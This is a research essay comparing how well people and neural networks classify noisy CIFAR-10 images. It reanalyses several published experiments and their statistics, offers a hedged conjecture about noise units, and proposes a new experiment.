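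An older result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow band explains human inefficiency. In *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) removed the high frequencies from line drawings and silhouettes, so the ideal observer could not use them either. If people were inefficient because they neglected fine detail, their efficiency should have gone up, but it did not. Perhaps the filter also removed frequencies that people were using, or the ideal observer gained little from the fine detail of such simple shapes.

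The bands don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10 either. A picture 32 pixels wide contains at most 16 cycles across its width, fewer than the 19 at which the human band is centred for larger photographs. People looking at CIFAR-10 must rely on lower frequencies than they would in a sharp picture, and the band may move when the size changes. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports that the frequency people use for letters rises only as the 2/3 power of the letters' line frequency, although the researchers had expected the two to rise in proportion. Subramanian and colleagues expect the width in octaves to stay the same at other sizes, but not the centre. The centre matters more for white noise, because moving a band of fixed width in octaves down one octave cuts the noise power inside it to a quarter.

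## Two experiments with people on noisy CIFAR-10 images

In two published experiments, people classified CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, and the results disagree sharply. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, reported that a person got 90% of the pictures right in noise with an SD of 0.05, while the better of two networks got 61%. Kumbhar and colleagues found that most people got only 40% to 50% right in noise of 0.04, and that their network did as badly in noise of 0.75 as a person did in noise of about 0.06.

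### Sixty students and clean pictures

Ho-Phuoc mainly wanted a better measure of human accuracy on clean pictures. Researchers were already claiming that networks had overtaken people on ImageNet, but the human score behind that claim came from only two people, one of whom labelled 1,500 pictures and the other 258. They had to choose among 1,000 categories and made some errors because they didn't know the right category existed. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because its ten classes are easy to remember.

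Ho-Phuoc split the 10,000 test pictures into ten groups of 1,000 and gave each group to six students, sixty in total. The students first looked through as many of the training pictures as they liked. None of them went through all 50,000, because they already knew what things like cats and ships look like. In the test, they saw one colour picture at a time and chose one of the ten classes, without learning whether the answer was right. There was no time limit, and students could pause after every 50 pictures and spread the task over a few days. Ho-Phuoc rejected the data of some students who had not followed the instructions.

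The students averaged 93.91%, with a standard deviation of 1.52 points, apparently between students. The best network, a wide residual network trained on pictures with random patches cut out, scored 96.96%. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input. A narrower residual network scored 96.18% when trained with patches cut out and 95.33% without. LeNet, a simple network originally designed to read handwritten characters, scored 80.86%. The best students in each group of six averaged 95.78%, still below the best network, and this slightly overstates people's accuracy because choosing the top scorer selects partly for luck.

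Other measurements on clean pictures agree fairly well with the students' average. The 94% that Andrej Karpathy reported for a human in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* was his own score on 400 pictures, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A much larger set of answers, CIFAR-10H, comes from *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020). It contains 511,400 answers from 2,570 online workers, about 51 for each test picture, and average accuracy was 95%. Individual workers ranged from 71% to 100%, so one person's score can be far from the average.

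People can also be much less accurate. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three online workers labelled each of the 50,000 training pictures. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time, which is worse than a single student in Ho-Phuoc's experiment. The training pictures should be about as hard as the test pictures, so the workers were probably less careful or less practised than the students.

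### Pictures that every student got right

With six answers for every picture, Ho-Phuoc could sort the test set by how hard people found it.

| Students who got the picture wrong, out of six | Number of pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,929 |
| 1 | 1,247 |
| 2 | 398 |
| 3 | 212 |
| 4 | 121 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 6 | 29 |

On the 7,929 easy pictures, which no student missed, the best network scored 98.64%, or about 108 errors. Ho-Phuoc concluded that networks are still less reliable than people on easy pictures, and suggested using this subset to evaluate future networks. On the other 2,071 pictures, which at least one student missed, the best network scored about 90.5% and the students averaged 70.6%. Even LeNet beat the students on pictures that at least three of the six got wrong.

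The comparison on easy pictures is unfair to the networks, though. The students score 100% by definition, because Ho-Phuoc used their answers to choose the pictures. For a fairer estimate from the numbers in the table, we can set one student in each group aside and keep the pictures that the other five all got right. On average there are 8,137 of these, made up of the 7,929 that all six got right and a sixth of the 1,247 that only one student missed. The student who was set aside got 7,929 of them right, or 97.4%. A seventh student would probably do slightly better than that on the 7,929 pictures, but would still fall short of the network's 98.64%. These data therefore give no good reason to think that people are more reliable than the best network on easy pictures.

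The same selection makes people look too weak at the other end of the table, where they score 0% on 29 pictures by definition. Some of those pictures may have wrong labels. Ho-Phuoc looked at them and thought that most were hard because two classes looked alike, such as cat and dog or deer and horse, rather than because the pictures were blurred or grainy. The networks seemed less prone to such mix-ups. Ho-Phuoc suggests that people try to make sense of the whole scene, while a network can match details with pictures from its training. This is a guess, and Ho-Phuoc notes that testing it would require studying how similar the hard test pictures are to the training pictures.

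### One person in noise

Ho-Phuoc added the noise to further test whether the networks could generalise. The two best networks, neither of which had trained on noise, classified all 10,000 test pictures with noise of 0.03 and again with 0.05. One person who had not been among the sixty students classified 1,000 of the pictures with noise of 0.05, to give what Ho-Phuoc calls a rough estimate of human performance.

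| Observer | Clean pictures | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network with cut-out patches | 96.96% | 84.40% | 60.90% |
| Residual network with cut-out patches | 96.18% | 77.35% | 52.06% |
| People | 93.91% (sixty students) | not tested | 90.10% (one person) |

Noise of 0.05 is faint, yet it raised the wide network's error rate from 3% to 39%. Most of that rise came between 0.03 and 0.05, so a small difference in noise in this range can greatly change a network's score.

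Ho-Phuoc took the result as evidence that even the best networks lack a "genuine capability of generalization", but conceded that they would probably do better if trained on noisy pictures. Ho-Phuoc cites a similar result from 2017, when Dodge and Karam had people and networks tell apart ten dog breeds from ImageNet. Networks matched or beat people on good pictures but did far worse than people on noisy or blurred ones. The people in that experiment could also look for as long as they liked.

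The person scored 29 points higher than the better network, and the standard error of the person's score is 0.9 points. Another person might well have scored several points lower but would still have been far ahead, so one person is enough to establish that these two networks do worse than people on images with this noise.

How much the noise lowered the person's score is much less certain. The score was 3.8 points below the students' average on clean pictures, but Ho-Phuoc doesn't report this person's own score on clean pictures. Given how much the students differed from one another, the noise could have lowered the score by anything from about half a point to 7 points. Ho-Phuoc gives the SD of the noise and the range of the pixel values, but not the size of the pictures on the screen or whether the three colour channels shared the same noise.

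### Answers at a beep

Kumbhar and colleagues wanted to model how long people take to recognise things. They hoped such a model might eventually help to explain dyslexia, in which people read much more slowly than others of the same age and education. They used noise mainly to spread the accuracy of people and networks over a wide range, so that they could compare how accuracy grows with time.

The experimenters turned the pictures grey, added the noise and enlarged them from 32 × 32 to 190 × 190 pixels, so each original pixel covered about 6 × 6 pixels on the screen. Five people aged 20 to 25 each did a session of about an hour. They answered using ten keys on a keyboard, one for each class. The key for most classes was the first letter of the name, but automobile was U and deer was E, because airplane had A and dog had D. Participants kept their index fingers on F and J and had to remember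 the rest.

Each picture stayed on the screen for 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds, then vanished as a beep sounded. The participant had to press a key at the beep, and an answer more than 100 milliseconds early or late didn't count. After each trial, the screen showed whether the answer had been too quick, too slow or on time. Each deadline had its own block of 100 trials with randomly chosen test pictures.

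The beep sets a fixed deadline, so people get the same time for easy and difficult pictures. When people choose their own time, they take longer over difficult pictures, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, so slow answers may be less accurate than quick ones even though more time helps. Every participant did the blocks in the same order, from the longest deadline to the shortest, so practice and tiredness may also have affected the scores. In their later experiment, Subramanian and colleagues reversed the order for about half the participants.

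Even the longest deadline is short for this task. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports that median answer times in CIFAR-10H were about 1 to 2 seconds. The CIFAR-10H workers saw clean colour pictures and chose from a ring of labels on the screen, so their times include finding the right label and are not directly comparable with the time taken to press a key. But they had also been asked to answer quickly, and the median time was below 1.5 seconds for only 60% of the pictures.

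All five participants saw pictures with noise of 0.04. Accuracy generally rose with the deadline, and at 1,000 milliseconds most of them got 40% to 50% right, while one did better. Another participant, whom Kumbhar and colleagues call Human#2, also did the task with no noise and with noise of 0.08 and 0.16. Human#2's accuracy was close to the chance level of 10% at deadlines of up to 400 milliseconds. At longer deadlines, accuracy tended to fall as the noise increased, but Human#2 made errors even without noise. Human#2 was also the only participant who knew the purpose and method of the experiment, and the comparison with the network uses human data from this participant alone.

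### A network that can answer early

An ordinary network does the same amount of computation for every picture and produces one classification at the end. Kumbhar and colleagues needed a network that could also produce a quicker, less accurate classification, so they used MSDNet (Multi-Scale Dense Network). Their version had 15 layers and seven exits. Each exit is a small classifier that classifies the picture using what the network has computed up to that point. The first exit came after three layers, and there was another every two layers after that. Reaching the first exit took 3.56 million arithmetic operations, and reaching the last took 12.21 million.

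The network trained all its exits together by reducing a weighted sum of their losses:

L = average over the training pictures of (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w₇ℓ₇),

where ℓₖ is the loss at exit k and wₖ is its weight. Early layers therefore have to serve the first exit as well as prepare features for the last. MSDNet helps with this by handling each picture at several resolutions at once, so that even the first exit has some coarse, overall information about the picture. Kumbhar and colleagues deliberately weakened the early layers to stop the first exits from becoming too accurate. Some of the gradual rise in accuracy from exit to exit is therefore a choice they made in the design.

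The network trained on greyscale pictures for 300 passes through the training set. About half of the pictures had added noise, with SDs from 0 to 0.15 in steps of 0.02. Unlike the networks in Ho-Phuoc's test, this one had therefore trained on noisy pictures, and its range of SDs covered nearly all the noise levels that Human#2 saw.

Kumbhar and colleagues then measured the accuracy of every exit at noise levels extending far beyond the training range. Later exits were more accurate at every level, and stronger noise lowered the accuracy of every exit. Kumbhar and colleagues report that noise weaker than about 0.5 had very little effect, although 0.5 is more than three times the strongest noise in the training pictures.

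### The factor of 15 and the 0.6%

Kumbhar and colleagues summarise the comparison in two numbers. The first uses equivalent input noise, which they estimated from the noise level at which accuracy begins to fall noticeably. This was about 0.04 for Human#2 and 0.6 for the network:

0.6 ÷ 0.04 = 15.

They therefore conclude that the network's equivalent noise is 15 times a person's. The 0.6 comes from the caption of their graph, but in the main text they write "perhaps 0.5", which would make the ratio 12.5.

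The second number is the relative efficiency, a ratio of noise variances. To find it, Kumbhar and colleagues plotted both sets of curves on one graph, after lining up milliseconds with arithmetic operations by eye. The network's curve for noise of 0.75 seemed to correspond to a human curve for noise of about 0.06. The efficiency is then

(0.06 ÷ 0.75)² = 0.08² = 0.0064, or about 0.6%.

This calculation counts only the added noise. By the straight-line formula from the previous section, E = k(N + N_eq), each observer is limited by the added and the equivalent noise together. The pictures have the same contrast for both observers, so E is the same, and at equal accuracy the ratio of the two total variances shows how well the person uses the pictures compared with the network:

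(0.06² + 0.04²) ÷ (0.75² + 0.6²) = 0.0052 ÷ 0.9225 = 0.0056, or about 0.56%.

The correction makes almost no difference, because the equivalent noise is a similar fraction of the added noise in both observers.

| Comparison | Person | Network | Network SD ÷ person SD | Person variance ÷ network variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise at equal accuracy | 0.06 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 0.64% |
| Equivalent noise, from the caption | 0.04 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.44% |
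| Equivalent noise, from the main text | 0.04 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.64% |
| Added and equivalent noise combined | 0.072 | 0.96 | 13.3 | 0.56% |

All four rows give about the same factor, 12.5 to 15 in SD. Suppose that a person's accuracy depends on noise in the same way as the network's, but at noise levels 12.5 times lower. Then the level at which accuracy starts to fall will be 12.5 times lower, and so will the level at which it reaches 40% or any other value. Equivalent noise describes the first of these levels and relative efficiency the second. "15 times" and "0.6%" therefore largely restate a single scale factor, rather than being separate findings about internal noise and the use of information. Measurements at one contrast also cannot separate internal noise from poor use of information.

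The formula can also be applied to clean pictures. Without the added noise, the person's total noise variance falls from 0.0052 to 0.0016, a factor of 3.25. If the network's equivalent noise is 0.5, its total variance falls from 0.8125 to 0.25, which is also a factor of 3.25. Two observers who were equally accurate in noise should therefore be about equally accurate on clean pictures, provided that accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio in the same way for both. But even LeNet got 81% of Ho-Phuoc's clean colour pictures right, so a 15-layer network would probably be much more accurate than a person who has to answer within a second. If the network was more accurate on clean pictures, extra noise in the pixels can't account for all of the person's errors.

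### How precise the scores are

An accuracy p measured on n pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The ranges below extend two standard errors either way.

| Score | Pictures | Accuracy | Standard error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho-Phuoc's person, noise of 0.05 | 1,000 | 90.1% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |
| Ho-Phuoc's best network, noise of 0.05 | 10,000 | 60.9% | 0.5 points | 60% to 62% |
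| One block in Kumbhar and colleagues' experiment | 100 | 45% | 5.0 points | 35% to 55% |
| One block at chance level | 100 | 10% | 3.0 points | 4% to 16% |

With 100 trials per block, the difference in accuracy between two blocks has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so Human#2's accuracy would have to change by about 14 points between two noise levels before one could be fairly sure that the noise caused the change. The uncertainty is somewhat larger in practice, because answers given at the wrong time didn't count, which left fewer than 100 trials. Luck alone could produce the spread from 40% to 50% among most of the participants.

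In describing the tests of Human#2, Kumbhar and colleagues also mention 500 images per block, which would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. Each of the five deadlines had 100 trials, so 500 is probably the total for one noise level. Human#2 was near chance at 200 and 400 milliseconds, so only about 300 of those trials are very informative about the effect of noise. Pooling those 300 could reveal a drop of about 8 points between two noise levels.

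This is too little data to estimate the equivalent noise of Human#2 with any precision. The tests included no noise levels between 0 and 0.04 or between 0.04 and 0.08. If the true value were 0.02, the ratio of the network's 0.6 to it would be 30 instead of 15, and if it were 0.08, the ratio would be 7.5. Kumbhar and colleagues call their estimate "perhaps 0.04", but they state the ratio of 15 without qualification in the abstract.

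The efficiency has a similar weakness, because it relies on a noise level of 0.06, which Human#2 never saw. Kumbhar and colleagues chose that value because the network's curve seemed to fall between the human curves for 0.04 and 0.08. Those two levels would give efficiencies of 0.3% and 1.1%, and the scores are too imprecise to show where between them the match lies. Other people may also differ from Human#2, since one participant had clearly better scores. Still, even at 1.1% the network would tolerate more than nine times as much noise as the person, so better data on Human#2 would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

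Sampling error cannot explain the difference between the two experiments either. A block score of 45% is nine standard errors below the 90% that the person in Ho-Phuoc's experiment scored, even though the noise in that block was slightly weaker.

### Later experiments with people

Nobody seems to have published another test of people on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The larger sets of human answers, CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, cover only clean images. CIFAR-10N comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, and the noise in its name refers to wrong labels.

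Later experiments with noisy pictures have used ImageNet photographs instead. Subramanian and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the CIFAR-10 experiment, used the same beep method. They recruited 193 online workers and kept the data of 148, after excluding those who missed the beep by more than 100 milliseconds in over half their trials. Forty-five of the 148 did the experiment with noise. Their results are much more reliable than results from five people, but they can't replace the missing CIFAR-10 scores because the photographs were sharper, the contrast was only 20% and there were 16 classes. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, people practised on noisy ImageNet photographs over four sessions. Each picture started as pure noise and gradually became clearer until the participant felt confident enough to answer.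 This gives people something like the noise training that networks get, but no one has done it with CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test of people on CIFAR-10 pictures with worst-case changes. Three members of the research team classified 2,629 test pictures that an attack had altered so that the team's best network misclassified them. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is less than the SD of the noise in Ho-Phuoc's test. The three got about 64% right on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer showed the labelled object clearly or appeared to show something else.

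These were the pictures on which the network had failed, so they were harder than average. If the three people had got the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.5%, almost the same as the 90.1% that Ho-Phuoc's participant scored in random noise. That estimate is optimistic, because the three never saw those other pictures. The attack also targeted the network, and changes designed to mislead people might have lowered the three people's scores further.

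## Why the two experiments give opposite results

The two experiments got different results for people as well as for networks. In noise of similar strength, Ho-Phuoc's participant got about twice as many pictures right as most participants in the experiment by Kumbhar and colleagues, and noise that greatly reduced the accuracy of Ho-Phuoc's networks had almost no effect on theirs. These two differences probably have different causes. Whether the network was trained on noise largely determines whether it does better than people, and several other experiments support this. But noise training doesn't explain why the network's lead was so large in Kumbhar and colleagues' experiment, a factor of 12.5 to 15 in SD. The one-second deadline probably explains much of that lead, and a mix-up of units may explain some of it.

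### Networks that never trained on noise

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested five people and three well-known networks on ImageNet photographs with added uniform noise. The networks had been trained only on ordinary photographs. The paper measures the noise by its width, the most it can change a pixel value in either direction. A width of 0.1 corresponds to an SD of 0.058, close to Ho-Phuoc's 0.05.

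| Observer | No noise | Noise of width 0.1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

VGG-16 was nine points more accurate than the people without noise and 31 points less accurate with it. The five people each classified 1,280 pictures spread evenly over eight noise levels, which makes 800 pictures per level, so their loss of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 2 points. The networks' losses were far larger than that error.

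These people worked under conditions much more like those of Kumbhar and colleagues than Ho-Phuoc's. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed at once by a patch of strong noise intended to stop the brain from processing the picture further, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 classes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a much longer version of the same work, reports that the pictures were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast. A short look at a grey picture is therefore not enough to give an untrained network the advantage. In a second experiment by Dodge and Karam that Ho-Phuoc cites, people saw pictures with noise or blur for 100 milliseconds and still did better than the networks.

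The size of the gap doesn't carry over directly to CIFAR-10, because the photographs were much sharper. They spanned three degrees of visual angle. If people saw them at the networks' input resolution of 224 pixels across, or higher, each degree contained about 75 pixels or more, which is finer than the eye can resolve. The eye therefore averaged away some of the noise. The networks could have done this averaging too, but their training hadn't required it.

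At a noise width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet called almost every picture a bottle. An observer that simply can't see the object should spread its guesses over the classes, as the people largely did. The networks' errors suggest that they responded to the noise as if it were evidence for a bottle. Training on noise can correct this because it shows the network the same kind of noise on pictures of every class.

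### Networks that did train on noise

For the 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained twenty networks, each a version of ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, from scratch on degraded pictures. Nine trained on a single type of degradation and eleven on two or more, at all the strengths used in the test. They consistently beat people on the degradation they had trained on, including uniform noise. So training on noise can take networks from clearly worse than people to better, on the same task and against the same human scores.

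The advantage was narrow. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance (6.25%) in uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. The frequency account described earlier would not predict this, because both kinds of noise vary independently at each pixel and so are equally strong at all frequencies. A more likely reason is that the network had learned to rely on the pixel values that salt-and-pepper noise leaves intact, whereas uniform noise changes every value slightly.

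Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found better transfer in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*. Training with Gaussian noise also made their networks much more robust to shot, impulse and speckle noise, though only slightly more robust to blur. The networks were trained first on clear photographs and then on pictures that ranged from very noisy to clear, so they may have kept more of their general features than networks trained from scratch on one degradation. Kumbhar and colleagues used Gaussian noise for both training and testing, so their network only had to transfer from weaker noise to stronger, not between types of noise.

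Networks may no longer need explicit noise training to beat people. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, report that many recent networks outperform people in noise limited to certain frequencies. They attribute this partly to altered training pictures, but also to larger networks and very large collections of pictures with richer labels. Their conference abstract gives no scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. Ho-Phuoc's two networks date from 2018 or earlier and trained on only 50,000 pictures, so their failure in noise may be a poor guide to how the best networks perform now.

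### How much of the gap noise training explains

Results from CIFAR-10 itself allow a rough estimate. The noise-trained networks that Ford and colleagues tested got 90.4% right at σ = 0.075. Ho-Phuoc's participant got 90.1% at σ = 0.05. With these two as a match, the person's relative efficiency is

(0.05 ÷ 0.075)² = 0.44, or 44%.

If Ho-Phuoc had used such a network, it would therefore have tolerated 1.5 times as much noise as the person. Kumbhar and colleagues also found that the network tolerated more noise, but their ratio was much larger, at 12.5.

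The 44% efficiency is a rough estimate. The person's true score could have been anywhere from 88% to 92%, which puts the efficiency between about 30% and 60%. Some of the person's errors must also have come from ambiguous pictures rather than noise. Correcting for those would raise the estimate and widen the gap with Kumbhar and colleagues' 0.6%.

### People also improve with practice

Kumbhar and colleagues' network had far more training on noisy pictures than the people did. Its 300 passes through the training set included about 7.5 million noisy pictures. Each person saw about 500 at the standard noise level, and the feedback after each picture was about timing.

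Jang and Tong gave people and networks the same noisy pictures to learn from. They mixed each grey photograph S with a noise picture N:

T = wS + (1 − w)N.

The noise had a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1/6, so it rarely needed clipping. The weight w is the photograph's share of the mixture. The mixture therefore has contrast w and noise with an SD of (1 − w)/6, which gives it the same signal-to-noise ratio as a full-contrast picture with σ = (1 − w)/(6w).

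| Share of photograph (w) | Equivalent noise SD at full contrast |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |

Twenty people practised on 800 photographs that gradually emerged from the noise. They were right about 90% of the time in every session, but they needed less and less of the photograph before they answered. What they learned also carried over to new photographs. In a separate test that showed these for 200 milliseconds, they tolerated more noise than they had before practising.

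Six standard networks did far worse than the people at first. After training on noisy versions of the same 800 photographs, the networks did slightly better than the people had before practising. Once the people had practised too, the two groups did not differ significantly. Jang and Tong mention that noise-trained networks clearly beat people in an earlier study, published with Malerie McCormack in 2021, but those people had not practised.

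The 2025 experiment is the best available evidence on noise training because it found all three outcomes using the same set of pictures. People did better when neither side had practised, networks did better when only they had practised, and the two did about equally well when both had. The test was still unequal, because the networks had already learned from a huge collection of clear photographs and the people had a lifetime of seeing in rain, snow and poor light.

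A second experiment tested what people learn from this practice. Sixteen people trained on noisy images of animals, and another sixteen on noisy images of vehicles and household objects. Each group improved significantly only on the kind of object it had trained on. Standard networks improved on both kinds, but networks that had first trained in moderate noise improved only on the trained kind, as people did. Jang and Tong conclude that people have already learned from everyday life how to deal with noise in general, and that practice teaches them how particular objects look in noise. However, people born with a filter for noise would show the same pattern, because they would also have nothing general left to learn. Either way, ordinary adults should not be treated as untrained observers in the sense that Ho-Phuoc's networks were.

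Together, these experiments show a fairly consistent pattern. In the table, "trained" refers to training on the kind of noise used in the test.

| Experiment | Network trained on noise? | Display time for people | More accurate or tolerant in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho-Phuoc | no | no limit | people |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | no | 0.2 s | people |
| Jang and Tong, standard networks | no | 0.2 s | people |
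| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | yes | 0.2 s | network |
| Jang and Tong, only networks trained | yes | 0.2 s | network, slightly |
| Kumbhar and colleagues | yes | 0.2 to 1 s | network, by a factor of 12.5 |

### One second and ten keys

Noise can't be the main reason why the people in Kumbhar and colleagues' experiment scored so low. Human#2 was close to chance at deadlines of up to 400 milliseconds even on pictures without noise. The people whom Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2017 saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, but they had a further 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 classes, and they got over 90% right at full contrast. A glance of 200 milliseconds is therefore enough to recognise most objects in sharp photographs. Human#2 lacked the time to decide, remember the right key and press it.

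*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* estimates that finding the right label and moving the mouse to it plausibly added about a second to each answer in CIFAR-10H. Pressing a key is quicker than using a mouse, but Kumbhar and colleagues' participants had to recall which of the ten keys to press, and the whole trial lasted a second at most. If they weren't ready at the beep, they had to guess.

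A simple model shows how much this matters. Let v be the accuracy a person would have with unlimited time to answer, and s the share of trials on which the answer has nothing to do with what the person saw, because they guessed or hit a random key. Guesses are right 10% of the time, so the measured accuracy is

p = (1 − s)v + 0.1s.

If v is 90%, the score of Ho-Phuoc's participant, and p is 45%, the middle of the range for Kumbhar and colleagues' participants, then s is 56%. With that many lost answers, even a person who recognised every picture would score only 50%. The lost answers include failures of recognition as well as slips of the finger, because people need time to make sense of a difficult picture, but none of them are due to noise in the picture.

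When Kumbhar and colleagues match a person's response time to the network's computation, they subtract 400 milliseconds for the eye's delay and for planning and making the movement. This corrects the timing but not the accuracy, which still includes wrong key presses and forced guesses. The efficiency calculation then counts these as failures to see through noise.

The effect on the efficiency can be large. Suppose s is 50%, so a measured accuracy of 45% corresponds to v = 80%. Going by the scores given earlier for networks trained on noise, a network falls to about 45% at a noise SD of roughly 0.75 but to 80% at only about 0.14. If the person saw noise of 0.06, the relative efficiency is 0.6% if the 45% is used for the match and

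(0.06 ÷ 0.14)² = 0.18, or 18%,

if the 80% is used. These are other researchers' colour networks, trained separately for each noise level, so the figures are only an illustration. They do show that lost answers alone could turn a modest difference into an enormous one.

Lost answers distort the other main figure in the opposite direction. If they are equally common at every noise level, they multiply every drop in accuracy by 1 − s. A true drop of 10 points then looks like 5, which is too small to detect in 100 trials, so accuracy seems to start falling at a higher noise level than it really does. The person's equivalent noise of 0.04 may therefore be too high, and the network's lead on this measure too small. The deadline can help explain the 0.6% but not the ratio of 15.

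In SATBench, the later experiment from the same group, participants did the same kind of task and were significantly more accurate without a deadline than with one. Subramanian and colleagues suspect this was partly because watching for the beep took some of the participants' attention.

### Colour, grain and screen size

Ho-Phuoc's pictures were in colour and Kumbhar and colleagues' were grey. Colour seems to help people only a little. In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, three people scored an average of 1.9 points lower on grey photographs than on colour ones, which was not a significant difference, while the networks scored 4.8 points lower. Colour may matter more at 32 × 32 pixels, where a green frog on a brown background can be hard to make out by shape alone. But it would have to matter more than twenty times as much as it did for those three people to explain a 45-point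 difference.

The two kinds of noise also differed in more than σ. Kumbhar and colleagues added the same noise, with a σ of 0.04, to all three colour channels. If Ho-Phuoc added independent noise to each channel, as is usual for colour pictures, averaging the channels would cut the brightness noise from 0.05 to 0.029. Kumbhar and colleagues would then have used brightness noise 1.4 times as strong, despite their lower σ. This too can explain only a small part of the difference in results, because noise of 0.04 had little effect on Human#2.

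Less is known about the screens. Kumbhar and colleagues let people use their own computers. Subramanian and colleagues' estimate for their own online participants would make the enlarged pictures about 1.9 cm across, or 17 original pixels per degree at normal viewing distance. If Ho-Phuoc's participant saw much smaller pictures or sat farther away, the eye would have averaged out more of the noise. Display differences could therefore change how much noise a person tolerates, but they would not make someone misidentify half the pictures when there is no noise.

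### The network's noise levels

Kumbhar and colleagues report that noise below 0.5 had very little effect on a network they had trained on noise of up to 0.15. This result is hard to believe as it stands. The networks that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.50 reached only 66%, even with a vote over many noisy copies of each picture. Those networks also had an easier task, because they could average independent noise over three colour channels, while grey noise is the same in all three.

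Kumbhar and colleagues state that they added the noise to pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1 and that they normalised the pictures by the mean and SD of each channel, but not which step came first. Loading code usually normalises last, as in a CIFAR-10 loader published by Microsoft. If a program adds noise to the output of such a loader, the noise is in normalised units, and a stated SD of 0.6 is only about 0.15 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

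What follows is conjecture. It shows how much the results would change if the noise added to the network's test images had been in normalised units, with a channel SD of 0.25. The human figures stay the same because a screen can only show pictures on the original scale.

| Quantity | As reported | If the network's noise was in normalised units |
|---|---|---|
| Noise below which the network lost little accuracy | 0.5 | 0.125 |
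| Network's equivalent noise | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Ratio to the person's equivalent noise (0.04) | 15 | 3.75 |
| Network noise matched to the person's 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Relative efficiency of the person | 0.6% | 10% |

Some programs instead divide CIFAR-10 pictures by about 0.20, which would make the ratio 3 and the efficiency 16%. In both cases the network would still outperform people, but by a margin much closer to the factor of 1.5 estimated above from Ho-Phuoc's participant and a noise-trained network.

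One coincidence favours the conjecture. If the training noise was on the original scale and only the test noise was in normalised units, the network's equivalent noise of 0.15 is exactly the upper limit of its training range. The network would then have performed well at the noise levels it was trained on and begun to fail above them, as one would expect.

But this conjecture explains the result only if Kumbhar and colleagues added noise differently in training and testing. If both used normalised units, the training noise reached only about 0.04 on the original pixels, and the network still handled noise more than three times as strong as any it was trained on. The result would then be less extreme but just as surprising. The conjecture also contradicts the paper's description of the test, which is a good reason not to treat 10% as a corrected figure.

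The original program would show how the group added noise in 2020, but the paper doesn't link to it. The public code for SATBench could show how they added noise to other pictures two years later, but that wouldn't prove they used the same method earlier.

Anyone with the original program could check whether the noise was added before or after normalisation by printing the standard deviation (SD) of the values that enter the network at σ = 0.75. Grey CIFAR-10 pictures have an SD of about 0.24. Adding noise on the 0 to 1 scale, without clipping, raises the SD to 0.79, which becomes about 3.2 after normalisation. Adding noise after normalisation gives an SD of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. Without the program, a researcher could retrain the network with each order of steps and see which one reproduces the published curves.

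### An experiment that would separate the causes

People and networks should classify the same image files, saved with the noise already added. This would give both the same noise scale, clipping and colour, so nobody would need to rely on a reported σ. The files could use four noise levels (0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20), with colour-noise and grey-noise versions of each. The grey noise would be identical in every channel, and the colour noise would be independent in each.

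Each person would classify pictures from all eight sets, once without a time limit and once with a beep at one second, for a total of 16 conditions. If 20 people each saw 25 pictures per condition, there would be 500 answers per condition. The difference between two conditions would then have a standard error of about 2.5 to 3 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of about 6 points. Half the people should start with the timed pictures and half with the untimed ones.

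The timed part needs one more condition, in which the screen shows the name of a class instead of a picture. A person who sees the word "deer" has no picture to recognise but still has to find the right key by the beep. The errors on these trials would directly measure how much the keys and the deadline lower scores, and researchers could correct the picture scores for this. If I am right about the cause, the same people should score above 90% on clean pictures without a time limit and around half that with the beep, and they should also make many errors on the words.

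One network design should be trained three times: on clean pictures, on pictures with Gaussian noise up to 0.20 and on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on clean pictures would probably do worse than the people, and the one trained on Gaussian noise would probably beat them by a small factor. The salt-and-pepper network would show whether a network can beat people without training on the test noise. To bring people's practice closer to the networks' training, a second group could first classify several hundred noisy pictures and see the right answer after each.

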